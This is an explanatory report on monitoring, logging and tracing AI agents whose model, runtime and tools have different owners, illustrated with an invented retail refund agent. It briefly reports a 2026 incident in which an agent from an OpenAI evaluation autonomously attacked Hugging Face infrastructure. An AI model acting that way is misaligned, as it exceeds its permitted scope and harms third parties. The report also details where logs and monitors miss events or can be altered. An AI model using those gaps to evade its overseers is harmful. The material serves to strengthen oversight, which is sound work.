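# Monitoring and Logging of Deployed AI Agents Whose Parts Have Different Owners

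## The parts of a deployed agent, their owners and what each owner can see

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and move records between databases. A log stores what an agent did, and a monitor examines its activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Agents make logging and monitoring harder mainly because one company rarely owns the whole system. The model tends to belong to one firm, the program around it to another, and the services it acts through to several more. Each firm records and checks its own part, so five companies may together hold a full account of what an agent did while each can read only a piece of it.

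*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with models, computing power, data or money. Excluding organisations that rarely appear in the documents leaves roughly 4,500, and the data does not cover private deals. A single agent draws on only a few of these firms, but the company using it may be unable to name them all.

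### One pass through the loop

An invented example of a retailer's refund agent shows how the parts fit together. A customer writes in the shop's chat window that she has sent back a coat and wants her £84 back. The runtime, the program that runs the agent's loop, combines the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of the available tools and their descriptions into one text. It sends that text to the model. The model can only return text, and here it returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The runtime recognises the format and passes the request to the retailer's order database. The database returns the order, and the runtime adds it to the text and sends all of it to the model again.

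The second reply is a request to the payment tool to refund £84 to a particular account. The runtime forwards the request, the payment processor moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the runtime sends that confirmation to the model as well. The model then returns a message for the customer instead of a tool request, and the loop stops. The refund took three model calls and two tool calls, and no employee of the retailer looked at any of them.

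Other parts surround the loop. An identity system issues the credentials that let the runtime into the database and the payment service. A cloud host supplies the machines. Safety products, often from yet another company, scan the text or the tool requests for problems. The number of parts one counts depends partly on whether one views the system from outside or inside. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one component from outside but contains a model, filters, review queues and custom settings.

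A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events in one component. The payment processor's log has a line for the £84, and the runtime's log has lines for all five calls. A trace is the linked records of one piece of work as it passes through several components, so a trace of the coat refund would run from the chat message to the payment confirmation. A span is one timed operation within a trace, such as a single model call. Most software writes logs routinely, but a trace also requires someone to link the components' records, usually by a shared identifier in an agreed format.

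Neither kind of record protects anybody until a monitor reads it. A monitor is a person or program that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert. An inline check is a safety check that runs before an action takes effect and can block it. An inline check on refunds could hold the £84 until the account number matched the one on the order, whereas a monitor that read the log a minute later could only report that the money had been sent.

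### Seven owners of one mistake

Suppose the £84 goes to the wrong account. The retailer's agent uses one company's model and a second company's agent platform. The platform supplies the runtime and calls the model under its own account with the model provider. A payment processor supplies the refund tool, a cloud host runs the machines, and an outside vendor sells the monitoring product. Inside the retailer, a product team built the refund service and a security team manages credentials and alerts.

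This could have happened in several ways. The order record may have listed an account the customer had closed. The runtime may have shortened the text to save money and dropped the line with the right number. The model may have returned the wrong one of two numbers, or the processor may have matched a correct number to the wrong payee. A different owner would hold the best evidence for each explanation. The table shows a plausible division of what each owner can see, though contracts and settings could widen or narrow any owner's view.

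| Owner | Sees | Cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of every model call and reply, with time, session and account | The payment itself; what the runtime removed before the call | Model calls from the platform's account, perhaps for all its customers at once |
| Agent platform | Each step of the loop: text sent, replies, tool requests, tool results | How the model arrived at a reply; what the processor did internally | One run of the agent, or one tool request before it leaves |
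| Payment processor | Amount, destination account, the credential used | The conversation and the reason for the refund | The payment, until it settles; the credential's access to its service |
| Cloud host | Machines, network traffic, storage, administrator sign-ins | What the traffic means, and usually its content | The machines, and everything on them |
| Monitoring vendor | Copies of the events that others forward to it | Anything nobody forwards | Often nothing; it sends an alert |
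| Retailer's product team | Its own instructions, the orders, the platform's dashboard, complaints | The model provider's records; sign-in records | The refund agent as a whole |
| Retailer's security team | Credentials, sign-ins, alerts | Which refunds are correct | The agent's credentials |

The first row follows a formal description in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). In that description, the company hosting the AI (the model provider) stores the input and output of each call with a time, a session and an account. It does not observe the agent's external actions, its tools or any processing before the call. In the refund case, the runtime sends the processor's confirmation to the model, so the model provider has a report of the payment but cannot check it.

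Even the instructions have several owners. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies place ahead of a user's message, points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions and see only those. The retailer's product team may therefore find nothing wrong with its refund policy and not know that the platform's instructions contained a conflicting rule.

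The owners in the last two rows of the table belong to one company, but patchy evidence from inside companies suggests that they don't share everything. Practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a company first needs an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a short factual card for each agent, but executives wanted it to show ownership and overall risk, while builders and security staff wanted technical detail.

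*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools, which has an interest in a high number, commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the result as rough. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9 per cent of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs of what their assistants did. Among the interviewees, six thought agents were not transparent, three thought they were partly transparent and four thought they were transparent.

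So a security team may know as little about the refund agent as an outside firm would. But the retailer's management can order its two teams to share records, which it can't order the payment processor to do.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) defines the accountability horizon as the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. This point is different for each actor. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, which are one step away. It may also know the firms they deal with, two steps away, but it may know nothing beyond that. For the model provider in the refund case, the agent platform is one step away and the retailer is two. The bank that received the £84 is three steps away, behind the payment processor.

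Cobbe and colleagues, writing about AI models that companies rent over a network, concluded that in many cases no one can reliably assess the risks. An assessment requires knowing both how a system was made, which the provider knows, and how people use it, which the customer knows. A less prominent point in the paper matters more for record-keeping. A company that cannot see the rest of the chain may not know whom it will have to answer to, and so may not know what records to keep or in what form. For example, the payment processor has no reason to store the platform's run number beside a refund if nobody has told it that the number will matter.

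Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a firm using an agent may be unaware of a risk that came from its suppliers. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons, they sometimes do not know that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when the parts are combined. More disclosure helps with the first problem but does little for the last. For example, a platform that shortens long texts and a retailer that keeps old account numbers on file are each harmless alone, but together they can cause an agent to send £84 to a stranger. Reed and colleagues would still hold the firm that uses the agent primarily responsible, with suppliers answering for what they contributed, knew and could control.

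Agents also make the chain less stable. Neumann and Singh describe agents that choose their tools while running, so the chain forms during each task. An agent that searches for a suitable service and uses it may add a company that no one at the retailer has heard of. Even a careful list of suppliers would soon be out of date.

In a real case from 2026, two companies each saw only part of an incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done. OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity inside one of its own evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company to call, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.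 They note that human attackers cause the same difficulty, but consider it urgent with agents because agents act quickly and can cause harm that no operator intended.

Cobbe and colleagues suggested some ways to extend the horizon: tracking data as it flows between companies, legal duties to disclose business arrangements, and identity checks on customers like those banks perform. They also mentioned that providers could monitor for misuse of their services, but they expected this and the identity checks to reach only a step or two along the chain. They were not optimistic about the problem as a whole.

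### What companies disclose: the 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public survey of what developers reveal about their agents. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates, of which 30 met the criteria for inclusion: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Each system had to work with little human oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skill, and to be significant by at least one measure, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth a billion dollars. These criteria exclude an agent that a retailer builds to handle its own refunds, but they allow the platforms on which the retailer might build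 it.

Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each took a group of fields across all the agents, which keeps the judgements comparable, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public documents and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Of these, 23 per cent replied in some form, and four replies were substantive.

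The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. They used a separate label where they could confirm that a feature did not exist. Most of the gaps are in safety, where 135 of the 240 fields (8 for each of 30 agents) are empty. Enterprise platforms are missing 66 per cent of their safety fields, browser agents 60 per cent and chat applications 44 per cent. Some of these companies may well have thorough internal controls, but where a field is empty, a retailer can't learn from public information what its platform checks.

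The fields on monitoring vary just as much. Ten of the 30 agents show the user detailed action traces and visible reasoning, while six give only a summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool traces (model providers may withhold the full text). Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. A retailer would need to do so to find one bad refund among thousands.

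Stopping an agent is better documented. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously do not: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let customers stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a retailer using one would have to halt all its refunds to stop a single refund. All these counts are as of 31 December 2025, and some will have changed since.

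Nearly all the indexed agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers with their own models. Three companies therefore receive the model calls of a very large share of the market. Staufer warns in the University of Cambridge's press release on the Index (*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 20 February 2026) that a fault in one model could cascade across hundreds of agents, and adds that the same dependence creates an opportunity for monitoring. Proposals to put model providers in charge of monitoring agents start from this dependence. For each agent, however, the provider sees only what is listed in the first row of the table.

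HubSpot Breeze is the closest match to the refund agent among the products that Staufer and colleagues examine closely. Businesses build agents on it by filling in templates, it runs only on OpenAI's models, and an event such as a database change can trigger an agent that works without anyone's approval. The researchers conclude that the platform and its customer jointly produce the agent and that neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Ownership is less divided with ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI controls both the model and the runtime and can see the setting the agent works in. Even then, OpenAI has limited control over what happens at external tools.

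### Three measures proposed in 2024, and what followed

Much of the present discussion goes back to Chan, Ezell and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they assess three ways of getting it. They use "deployer" for whoever runs an agent, or the model inside it, and serves it to users. In the refund case, the deployers in this sense are the agent platform and the model provider. Elsewhere, "deployer" means the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for its use, which in this case is the retailer.

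Their first measure is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's outputs that shows the recipient that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. In a request to a payment service, it could be just an extra line in the header. A fuller version would include a card listing the agent's permissions, its tools, and the people and companies responsible for it. From the card, the payment processor could see at once which agent had sent the £84 and whom to call.

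The second measure is real-time monitoring, the automated analysis of activity as it happens, which can flag or filter that activity. Chan and colleagues stress that this does not require anyone to store logs. They compare it to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages on arrival without keeping the conversations. Some cloud providers already sold model access with abuse monitoring and little or no data retention to customers worried about confidentiality. But a real-time monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a broken rule, an exceeded limit or a leak of sensitive data. It would probably miss a refund of an ordinary amount to a valid account that belongs to the wrong person.

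The third measure is activity logs, which record chosen inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out afterwards what happened. Deployers and tool providers would both keep them. The deployer's log may better show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's may better show the effects of the tool itself. More detail makes a log more useful but also more expensive and more invasive, since an agent's records can amount to records about its user. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted the amount of detail to rise with the risk. They called for more study of all three measures before anyone adopted them. Their main analysis assumes that the deployer can see an agent's inputs and outputs by default, which is true for a company that runs everything itself but only partly true for a refund agent whose parts have seven owners.

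Developers have been slow to adopt identifiers since then. According to Staufer and colleagues, 7 of the 30 indexed agents published stable identifying strings and network addresses at the end of 2025, while 6 used strings resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from.

Logging has made more progress, at least in written guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls a record of the full chain of execution a foundational control and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, makes it mandatory. It also calls for each running copy of an agent to have a persistent identity, since two copies of the same refund agent could otherwise be indistinguishable in the record. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026)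 goes further, arguing that traces and compliance documents are of no use for regulatory oversight or for settling liability unless they can show who controlled a given part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. A plain list of the five calls in the coat refund would not meet that requirement.

The hardest case is an agent that starts other agents. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when sub-agents start further sub-agents, the chain of accountability grows faster than any actor can trace it, and that every boundary between organisations gives each side a chance to blame the other. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If the platform's runtime handed the account lookup to a second agent on another company's servers, the retailer would have an eighth owner to deal with and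 might never learn of it.

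## Where records are made and what they contain

A refund agent can leave records at five points: the model provider's servers, a gateway if someone has installed one, the runtime, the tool provider's server, and the operating system and network beneath the runtime. A different event triggers a record at each point, and usually a different owner can switch the recording off. Because the triggers differ, the five sets of records overlap only partly, even when every owner keeps all the records it can.

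### The five recording points

The model provider's record begins when a request reaches its servers. It contains the text, time, account and session of each call, the version of the model that replied, the number of tokens processed (the word fragments that models work in and providers charge for), and whether the model stopped because it had finished or to call a tool. Only the provider can alter this record or stop keeping it, though some customers buy access on terms that rule out storing the text. After the model requests the £84 refund, the provider can't tell whether the runtime forwarded that request, blocked it or crashed, unless another call arrives with the result.

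A gateway is a server through which all model or tool calls must pass, so that its owner can record and check them in one place. It records every call that passes through, typically including the caller, destination, duration and size, and optionally the text. The retailer, the platform or an outside vendor might run the gateway, and whoever runs it decides what it keeps. It does not record calls that bypass it, as happens when a developer puts a model provider's key directly into a program.

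The runtime writes a record when it reaches a point in its code that a developer has instrumented, meaning that the developer has added instructions to record what happens there. Its records can be the most detailed of the five, because the runtime handles each model call, tool request and result. They are also the easiest to lose, since the platform's developers can change a setting or never instrument a step. For each tool call, the runtime can record the request it sent and the answer it got back, but not what happened inside the tool.

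The tool provider's server creates a record when a request arrives. The payment processor stores the amount, payee, credential and outcome because it needs them for its own accounts, and neither the platform nor the retailer can edit them. The retailer's order database is also a tool, but many databases log changes and not lookups, so there may be no record that the agent read the order.

The operating system can record each program that starts, each file that a program opens and each network connection. Some collectors use a tracing program that intercepts every request to the core of the operating system, so they record events as they happen. Others use fewer resources by taking snapshots at intervals, but they miss whatever starts and ends between two snapshots. The machine's administrator controls these records, as does any intruder or agent that obtains administrator rights. It is hard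 to tell from the records what an event meant, because an encrypted connection to the payment processor looks much the same for a correct refund and a wrong one.

### OpenTelemetry's names for the steps of a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for logs, traces and measurements, and software for producing them. A common format lets one company's program send records to another company's store. But Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can both use OpenTelemetry correctly and still disagree about what a model call means. The project's semantic conventions address this by setting standard names for operations and for the attributes (labelled fields) attached to them.

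OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a post from May 2026, shows how the conventions for generative AI arrange a run as a tree of spans. The top span covers the agent's whole task, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it. The coat refund would produce six spans, one for the agent, three for the model calls and two for the tools.

| Span | Event that triggers it | Main attributes |
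|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | A program hands a task to an agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested |
| `chat` | The runtime calls a model | Provider; model requested and model that replied; reply identifier; token counts; reason for stopping |
| `execute_tool` | The runtime runs a tool | Tool's name and type; call identifier; optionally the arguments and the result |

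Few of these attributes are compulsory. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation name and provider name on every agent span. Developers must add the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when they have them, while token counts and the reply identifier are recommended. Even the provider's name can be wrong, because several hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other firms. The conventions therefore require only that the recording software identify the provider as accurately as it can.

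An agent span is internal if the agent runs inside the caller's process, and the same software can then record the steps beneath it. If the agent runs on a remote service, the span is a client span. A retailer that calls the platform's agent over the network would record a client span, and would have the steps beneath it only if the platform supplied them.

Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link tools to agents, have separate conventions. According to Wang, these define a span and a duration measurement for the side that calls the tool, define the same for the server that provides it, and specify how to pass a trace's identifier between them. This works only if both owners install recording software, which the protocol does not require.

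Prompts, replies and tool arguments are not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warn that message content is likely to include personal data. An older text, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could capture prompts to let its users turn capture off, and gave privacy as the first reason. The conventions also advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large, and they let recording software shorten messages, so a stored prompt may be incomplete even where the owner has switched capture on. Leaving out message content and tool arguments protects customers, but it means an investigator can see, for example, that a tool ran for 0.7 seconds without being able to see what the agent asked it to do.

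### Status of the conventions in 2026

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are less finished than some accounts suggest. Business Tech Navigator describes a release that establishes a unified framework for tracing model calls and agents. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* carried the label "Development" in April, and the project's own post in May called the conventions "under active development". In June they moved to a separate repository, and the notice at their old location, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, gives no sign of a stable version. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the main conventions and adds that every generative AI definition was still in development, with no tagged release. Wang found the same on 21 August. Business Tech Navigator also lists a tool-status attribute that does not appear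 in the project's own list, so developers would do better to take attribute names from the project.

This causes a practical problem for a system with several owners. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive versions, from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old names by default and to offer the new ones through a setting. So the platform and the monitoring vendor can both follow OpenTelemetry's instructions and still use different names for the same thing. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists silent failures among the reasons to care about names. A dashboard that searches for an old attribute name finds nothing, and an operator can easily take the empty chart to mean that nothing is wrong.

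### One refund in three records

The table below gives invented but plausible records of the moment when the agent refunds the £84. The platform has left content capture off.

| Field | Model provider | Platform's runtime | Payment processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | `chat`, reply complete | `execute_tool issue_refund` | `refund.created` |
| Time | 13:02:11.480 UTC | 13:02:11.655 UTC, lasting 0.7 seconds | 14:02:12 UK time |
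| Identifier | Reply `resp_71c`, containing tool request `call_9f2` | `call_9f2`, in conversation `conv_308` | `rf_55018` |
| Who acted | The platform's account | Agent `refund-helper`, version 3.2 | Credential ending 7Q |
| Amount | "84.00", within the reply text | Not recorded | 8400 (pence) |
| Destination | Account ending 4471, within the reply text | Not recorded | Payee token `p_6630` |
| Outcome | Stopped to request a tool | No error | Accepted, awaiting settlement |

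All three records are accurate, but people who each saw only one would describe different events. The model provider's record shows that a model wrote some text. The platform's shows that a tool ran without error, but it omits the amount and destination, although the runtime handled both. The processor's shows a payment but doesn't mention a coat. "Success" also means something different in each record, and in none does it mean that the money has reached anyone. The tool request's identifier appears in the first two records but not in the processor's, so connecting the payment to the conversation requires some other link.

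None of the three outcomes would show that account 4471 belongs to a stranger. The correct account is in the order, which is in the text of the model call if the runtime passed the line on and the provider kept the text.

### Who authorised the action, and under which policy

An auditor who asks who allowed a refund gets an account, an agent's name and a credential, but not the person or rule that allowed it. The full attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for scoring the quality of a reply, but none for who authorised an action or which policy permitted it. A developer could add one. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, a paper on combining agent traces with operating-system records, note that a span can carry almost any fact if someone puts it there. But other owners' software won't recognise the new field unless its name is agreed.

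*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format that does have such fields. Solozobov contrasts it with OpenTelemetry, whose traces record what happened in the system, whereas an auditor also wants to know whether the decision process was adequate. His format stores one record per decision. If a policy engine (a program that checks requests against written rules) made the decision, the record can name the policy, its version, the engine and the result. The record can also list each input with its source and version, the other systems whose output fed the decision, and what happens if one of those systems fails. Solozobov found no other source that proposed recording these links between systems as a separate requirement. The links may be the most useful part of the record for a refund that depends on seven owners.

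If a person overrides the system, the record must include what the system would have done, what the person chose instead, the person's name or pseudonym, and their reason. A record missing either the name or the reason fails validation. An optional field records the delay between the system's output and the person's response, which could show, for example, that an employee was approving refunds two seconds after they appeared.

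For the coat, the policy entry might record policy `refunds-uk`, version 12, result "allow" and no override. The auditor can see from this which rule applied. To find out who authorised the rule, the auditor has to look up version 12 in the retailer's own files, because the format has no field for a policy's author. The "allow" result also doesn't prove that the refund complied with the policy. Suppose version 12 permits refunds under £100 to the account used for the purchase, but the engine checks only the amount. It would return "allow" for a payment under £100 to a stranger. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the text of the policy with the inputs that the engine examined, and then with the payee in the processor's log.

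Solozobov describes Faramesh, an agent control system with the same limit by design. It records the action, the policy version and whether the system permitted, deferred or denied the request, but not the agent's reasoning. It can guarantee that an action was authorised when it ran, but not that it was the right action.

Solozobov's format also uses a hash chain to guard against later editing. Each record includes a short fingerprint computed from the record before it, so anyone who changes an old record breaks every link after it. Information that arrives later goes into a new record that refers to the old one. According to earlier work on secure logs that he cites, an intruder who has taken over the system can still delete records or append false ones despite the chain.

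A single independent researcher wrote the proposal, and he has not yet measured an implementation. His claim that none of more than 25 existing formats covers the same ground may be biased, since he designed the format himself. He acknowledges that when a neural network makes a decision, the format can store the inputs, the output and the permissions around them, but not the reasoning. He also expects the fields to become less informative as staff get used to filling them in, as happens with other paperwork.

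### The cost of keeping everything, and sampling

Solozobov estimates that a minimal decision record takes 200 to 500 bytes, one with context takes 2 to 5 kilobytes, and a full one takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. A system that makes a million decisions a day would store at most half a gigabyte of minimal records daily, or 5 to 20 gigabytes of full ones. Most companies can afford that much disk space. Speed may be the tighter limit, since he estimates that full records could cut the rate at which tamper-evident logs accept entries by a factor of 10 to 50. He calculated his estimates from other people's benchmarks.

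Storing the full text of model calls takes space that grows faster than the number of calls, because the runtime resends all the earlier text with each call. If every step adds a portion of text of about the same size, the records of *n* calls contain *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions, of which only *n* are new. The records of the three model calls in the coat refund contain six portions, and those of an agent that makes 50 calls contain 1,275. Software can avoid most of this duplication by saving each new piece of text once and referring to it in later records.

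The other way to save money is to keep only some records. Network engineers have done this for decades. A router on a busy link may record one packet in every thousand, and the operator multiplies the counts to estimate the traffic. The method works well for estimating proportions. Suppose the retailer processes 100,000 refunds and keeps a random 1 per cent of the records. If 5,000 refunds had the same fault, about 50 of them would be in the sample, and the retailer would estimate the total at 5,000, give or take roughly 700. But if one refund went to a stranger, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that its record was kept. Sampling suited network operators because they mostly wanted to know about volumes, whereas an investigator of agents often needs the record of one particular event.

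Divided ownership makes this much worse. If the model provider, the platform and the processor each independently kept records of 1 per cent of refunds, all three would have records of only one refund in a million. They would have to agree on which refunds to keep records of, which requires an identifier that all three receive.

It would be better to keep the suspicious cases and discard the routine ones, but software often has to choose before it can tell them apart. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that should be present when a span starts so that software can use them for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A bad refund and a good one have the same values for all five. Software can instead hold every span until the task ends and then decide, but this requires memory for all unfinished work and still depends on some visible sign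 of trouble.

Solozobov proposes keeping a minimal record of every decision and adding detail when a decision crosses a risk threshold. Each record is labelled with its level of detail, so an auditor can tell whether a missing field was left out deliberately or lost. This is sensible, but it would not capture enough detail about the £84 refund. The amount is ordinary and nothing marks the decision as risky, so the retailer would have only the minimal record, which need not include the policy, its version or the order data that the decision relied on. Also keeping full records for a random sample of decisions would at least show how often such errors occur.

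### Checking the runtime against the operating system

One weakness of all the runtime's records is that they come from the software under examination. Wong and Chen separate what an agent's software reported from what the machine observed. A trace entry for a command does not prove that the command ran, and a program that did run may have opened files or contacted servers that the trace leaves out. Suppose the platform's runtime starts a helper program to prepare each refund request. The trace would show one tool call, while the operating system's records might show that the helper also sent data to an unlisted address.

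The difficulty lies in matching the two. The operating system identifies programs by process number and has no notion of agents or tool calls, and several agents may start the same program within the same second. ExecWeave, the system that Wong and Chen built, takes a command from the agent's trace and searches the operating system's records for processes that could correspond to it. The search lasts three seconds by default, or less if the tool call finishes or another command follows. If *K*(*s*) is the set of processes compatible with command *s*, the rule is

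$$\phi(s) = \begin{cases} r, & K(s) = \{r\} \\ \text{no link}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so ExecWeave links a command to a process only when it finds exactly one candidate. It labels the link as an inference and not as proof of cause. Wong and Chen prefer no answer to a guess because a false match can blame one agent for what another did.

ExecWeave also grades its evidence. An A means that a tracer recorded the process as it made the request. A B means that a periodic snapshot captured the process, and a C means that the event occurred during the session but no responsible process is known. Inferred links get a D. A finding takes the grade of its weakest supporting link. The grade does not depend on how serious the behaviour was, so a finding about a ruinous payment could be graded D.

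ExecWeave's matching rule can fail when records are missing. In constructed tests, it correctly made no link when there were several candidates. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process and left one lookalike, it could link the command to the lookalike. A much simpler matching rule did equally well on the same tests, so these results give no reason to prefer ExecWeave's rule.

The snapshot method often missed short-lived programs. Wong and Chen started such programs 30 times at each setting and counted how many the collector recorded. Programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds were recorded in 18 of 30 runs with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none with a snapshot every 500 milliseconds. At the 500-millisecond interval, the collector recorded programs lasting about a quarter of a second in 13 of 30 runs. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and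 each missed program could lead to a false match.

Observation also slowed the work. The median increase in running time was 62 per cent on the longest of three test jobs, 85 per cent on the middle one and 409 per cent on the shortest, which normally took less than a tenth of a second. The jobs used many files and short programs, so an agent that mostly waits for a model's replies might slow down less. All these results come from one version of the software on Linux, and the only trial with a real agent framework was a single run with a small local model. Methods that trace every request to the operating system leave fewer gaps, but Wong and Chen did not compare their overhead under controlled conditions.

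The larger limit for the refund agent is that operating-system records cover only the machine that produces them. They can confirm that the runtime connected to the payment processor at 13:02, and a complete trace with no such connection would contradict a log entry for a refund. Only the processor's own records show what it then did with the £84. The method is far more useful for coding agents, which do much of their work by starting programs and editing files on a machine that someone can monitor.

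## Joining records held by different owners

The model provider, the platform and the payment processor each hold an accurate record of the £84 refund, but the processor's record contains nothing that links it to the conversation. The owners can make such records easy to connect by attaching a common identifier to the work while it happens, or an investigator can compare times, accounts and text afterwards. A common identifier is far more reliable, but it requires every owner to cooperate before anything goes wrong.

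### How a trace identifier travels

Programs usually pass a shared identifier between companies in the `traceparent` header, a labelled line sent with a web request. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the header's format. For the coat refund, the header might contain `00-7c1e94d05ab3482f9e60d2b8417fa35c-b81f3a6e09d2c754-01`, which has four parts.

| Part | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
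| Version | `00` | The edition of the format |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e94d05ab3482f9e60d2b8417fa35c` | The whole piece of work; stays the same at every handoff |
| Parent identifier | `b81f3a6e09d2c754` | The span that sent this request; changes at every handoff |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded its own span |

When the customer's message arrives, the retailer's chat server generates a random trace identifier and sends it to the platform in a request header. Each program that receives the header keeps the trace identifier and creates a new identifier for its own span. When it sends a request to another program, it puts its span identifier in the header's parent field. If every owner stores these values, an investigator can collect the records with the same trace identifier and arrange them into a tree by following the parent identifiers.

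Suppose the owners in the refund case try this. The refund involves seven handoffs, three of them to the model provider.

| Handoff | What the receiver does with the header |
|---|---|
| Chat server to runtime | Stores it and passes it on |
| Runtime to model provider (three calls) | Ignores it, but returns its own identifier with each reply, which the runtime stores |
| Runtime to order database | Stores it with the lookup |
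| Runtime to payment processor | Removes it at the outer server and starts a new trace |
| Payment processor to bank | Receives no header, because the payment message has no place for one |

The model provider ignores the header, but this does little harm because the runtime records the provider's reply identifier (`resp_71c` for the call that requested the refund), which links their records just as well. The processor's behaviour is more damaging. Its own systems may trace the refund perfectly, but under a new identifier that nobody else has. The confirmation it returns includes its refund number, `rf_55018`, but the runtime doesn't store that number because the platform has left content capture off.

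The processor complied with the W3C standard, which lets a company restart a trace at the edge of its network because the company has little reason to trust identifiers from unknown senders.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each handoff preserves the header with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a trace with *n* handoffs survives whole with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten handoffs at 95 per cent each:

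$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

About four traces in ten would break somewhere, but a broken trace is still partly useful. If the ten handoffs form a single chain, an average of 7.6 of the ten receiving records would still connect to the start, across all traces. To keep 90 per cent of traces whole, each handoff would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

Real failures are seldom independent, though. A server that strips unfamiliar headers strips them from every request, so a retailer is more likely to find all its traces broken at the payment processor than 5 per cent of them. This makes the fault easier to find, because a single test refund would reveal it. But the missing records all come from the processor, which holds the only direct evidence that a refund was paid.

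*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes how a financial institution fixed this problem in the agents it used for customer identity checks. The logs of tool calls were good enough for debugging but lacked the case number under which the institution filed its decision, so auditors could not reliably trace a refused application to the documents and policy checks behind the refusal. The institution then required every tool call to include the case number in a header, and its auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls from that number alone. This is one practitioner account of one institution, which could impose the rule on its own tools.

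A business reference may also be kept where a tracing header would be lost. Many payment services let a merchant attach its own reference to a refund, and they store that reference for accounting. The platform could put the trace identifier in that reference, and the payment processor would store it without adopting anyone's tracing system.

### Calls and delegations form different graphs

Even a complete trace may not show who authorised a step. Each span in a trace has one parent, the operation that triggered it. Delegation is a different relationship, in which one party authorises another to do a task within certain limits. Sharma and Shah (2026), who propose an architecture for systems of agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a conventional trace may record every call without showing which actions took place under a particular delegation.

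Suppose the platform's runtime delegates account lookups to a second agent and, to save money, combines three customers' lookups into one request. The call graph then has one arrow from the runtime to the lookup agent, while the delegation graph has three, one for each customer's refund. If the lookup agent reads account 4471, the trace shows which request caused the read but not which refund's delegation authorized it.

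One permission can also be used in two traces. If the payment service is down, the refund may wait overnight until a scheduled program retries it. The retry starts a new trace but relies on the previous day's permission. If the retailer withdrew that permission during the night, neither trace would show that the retry should not have gone ahead.

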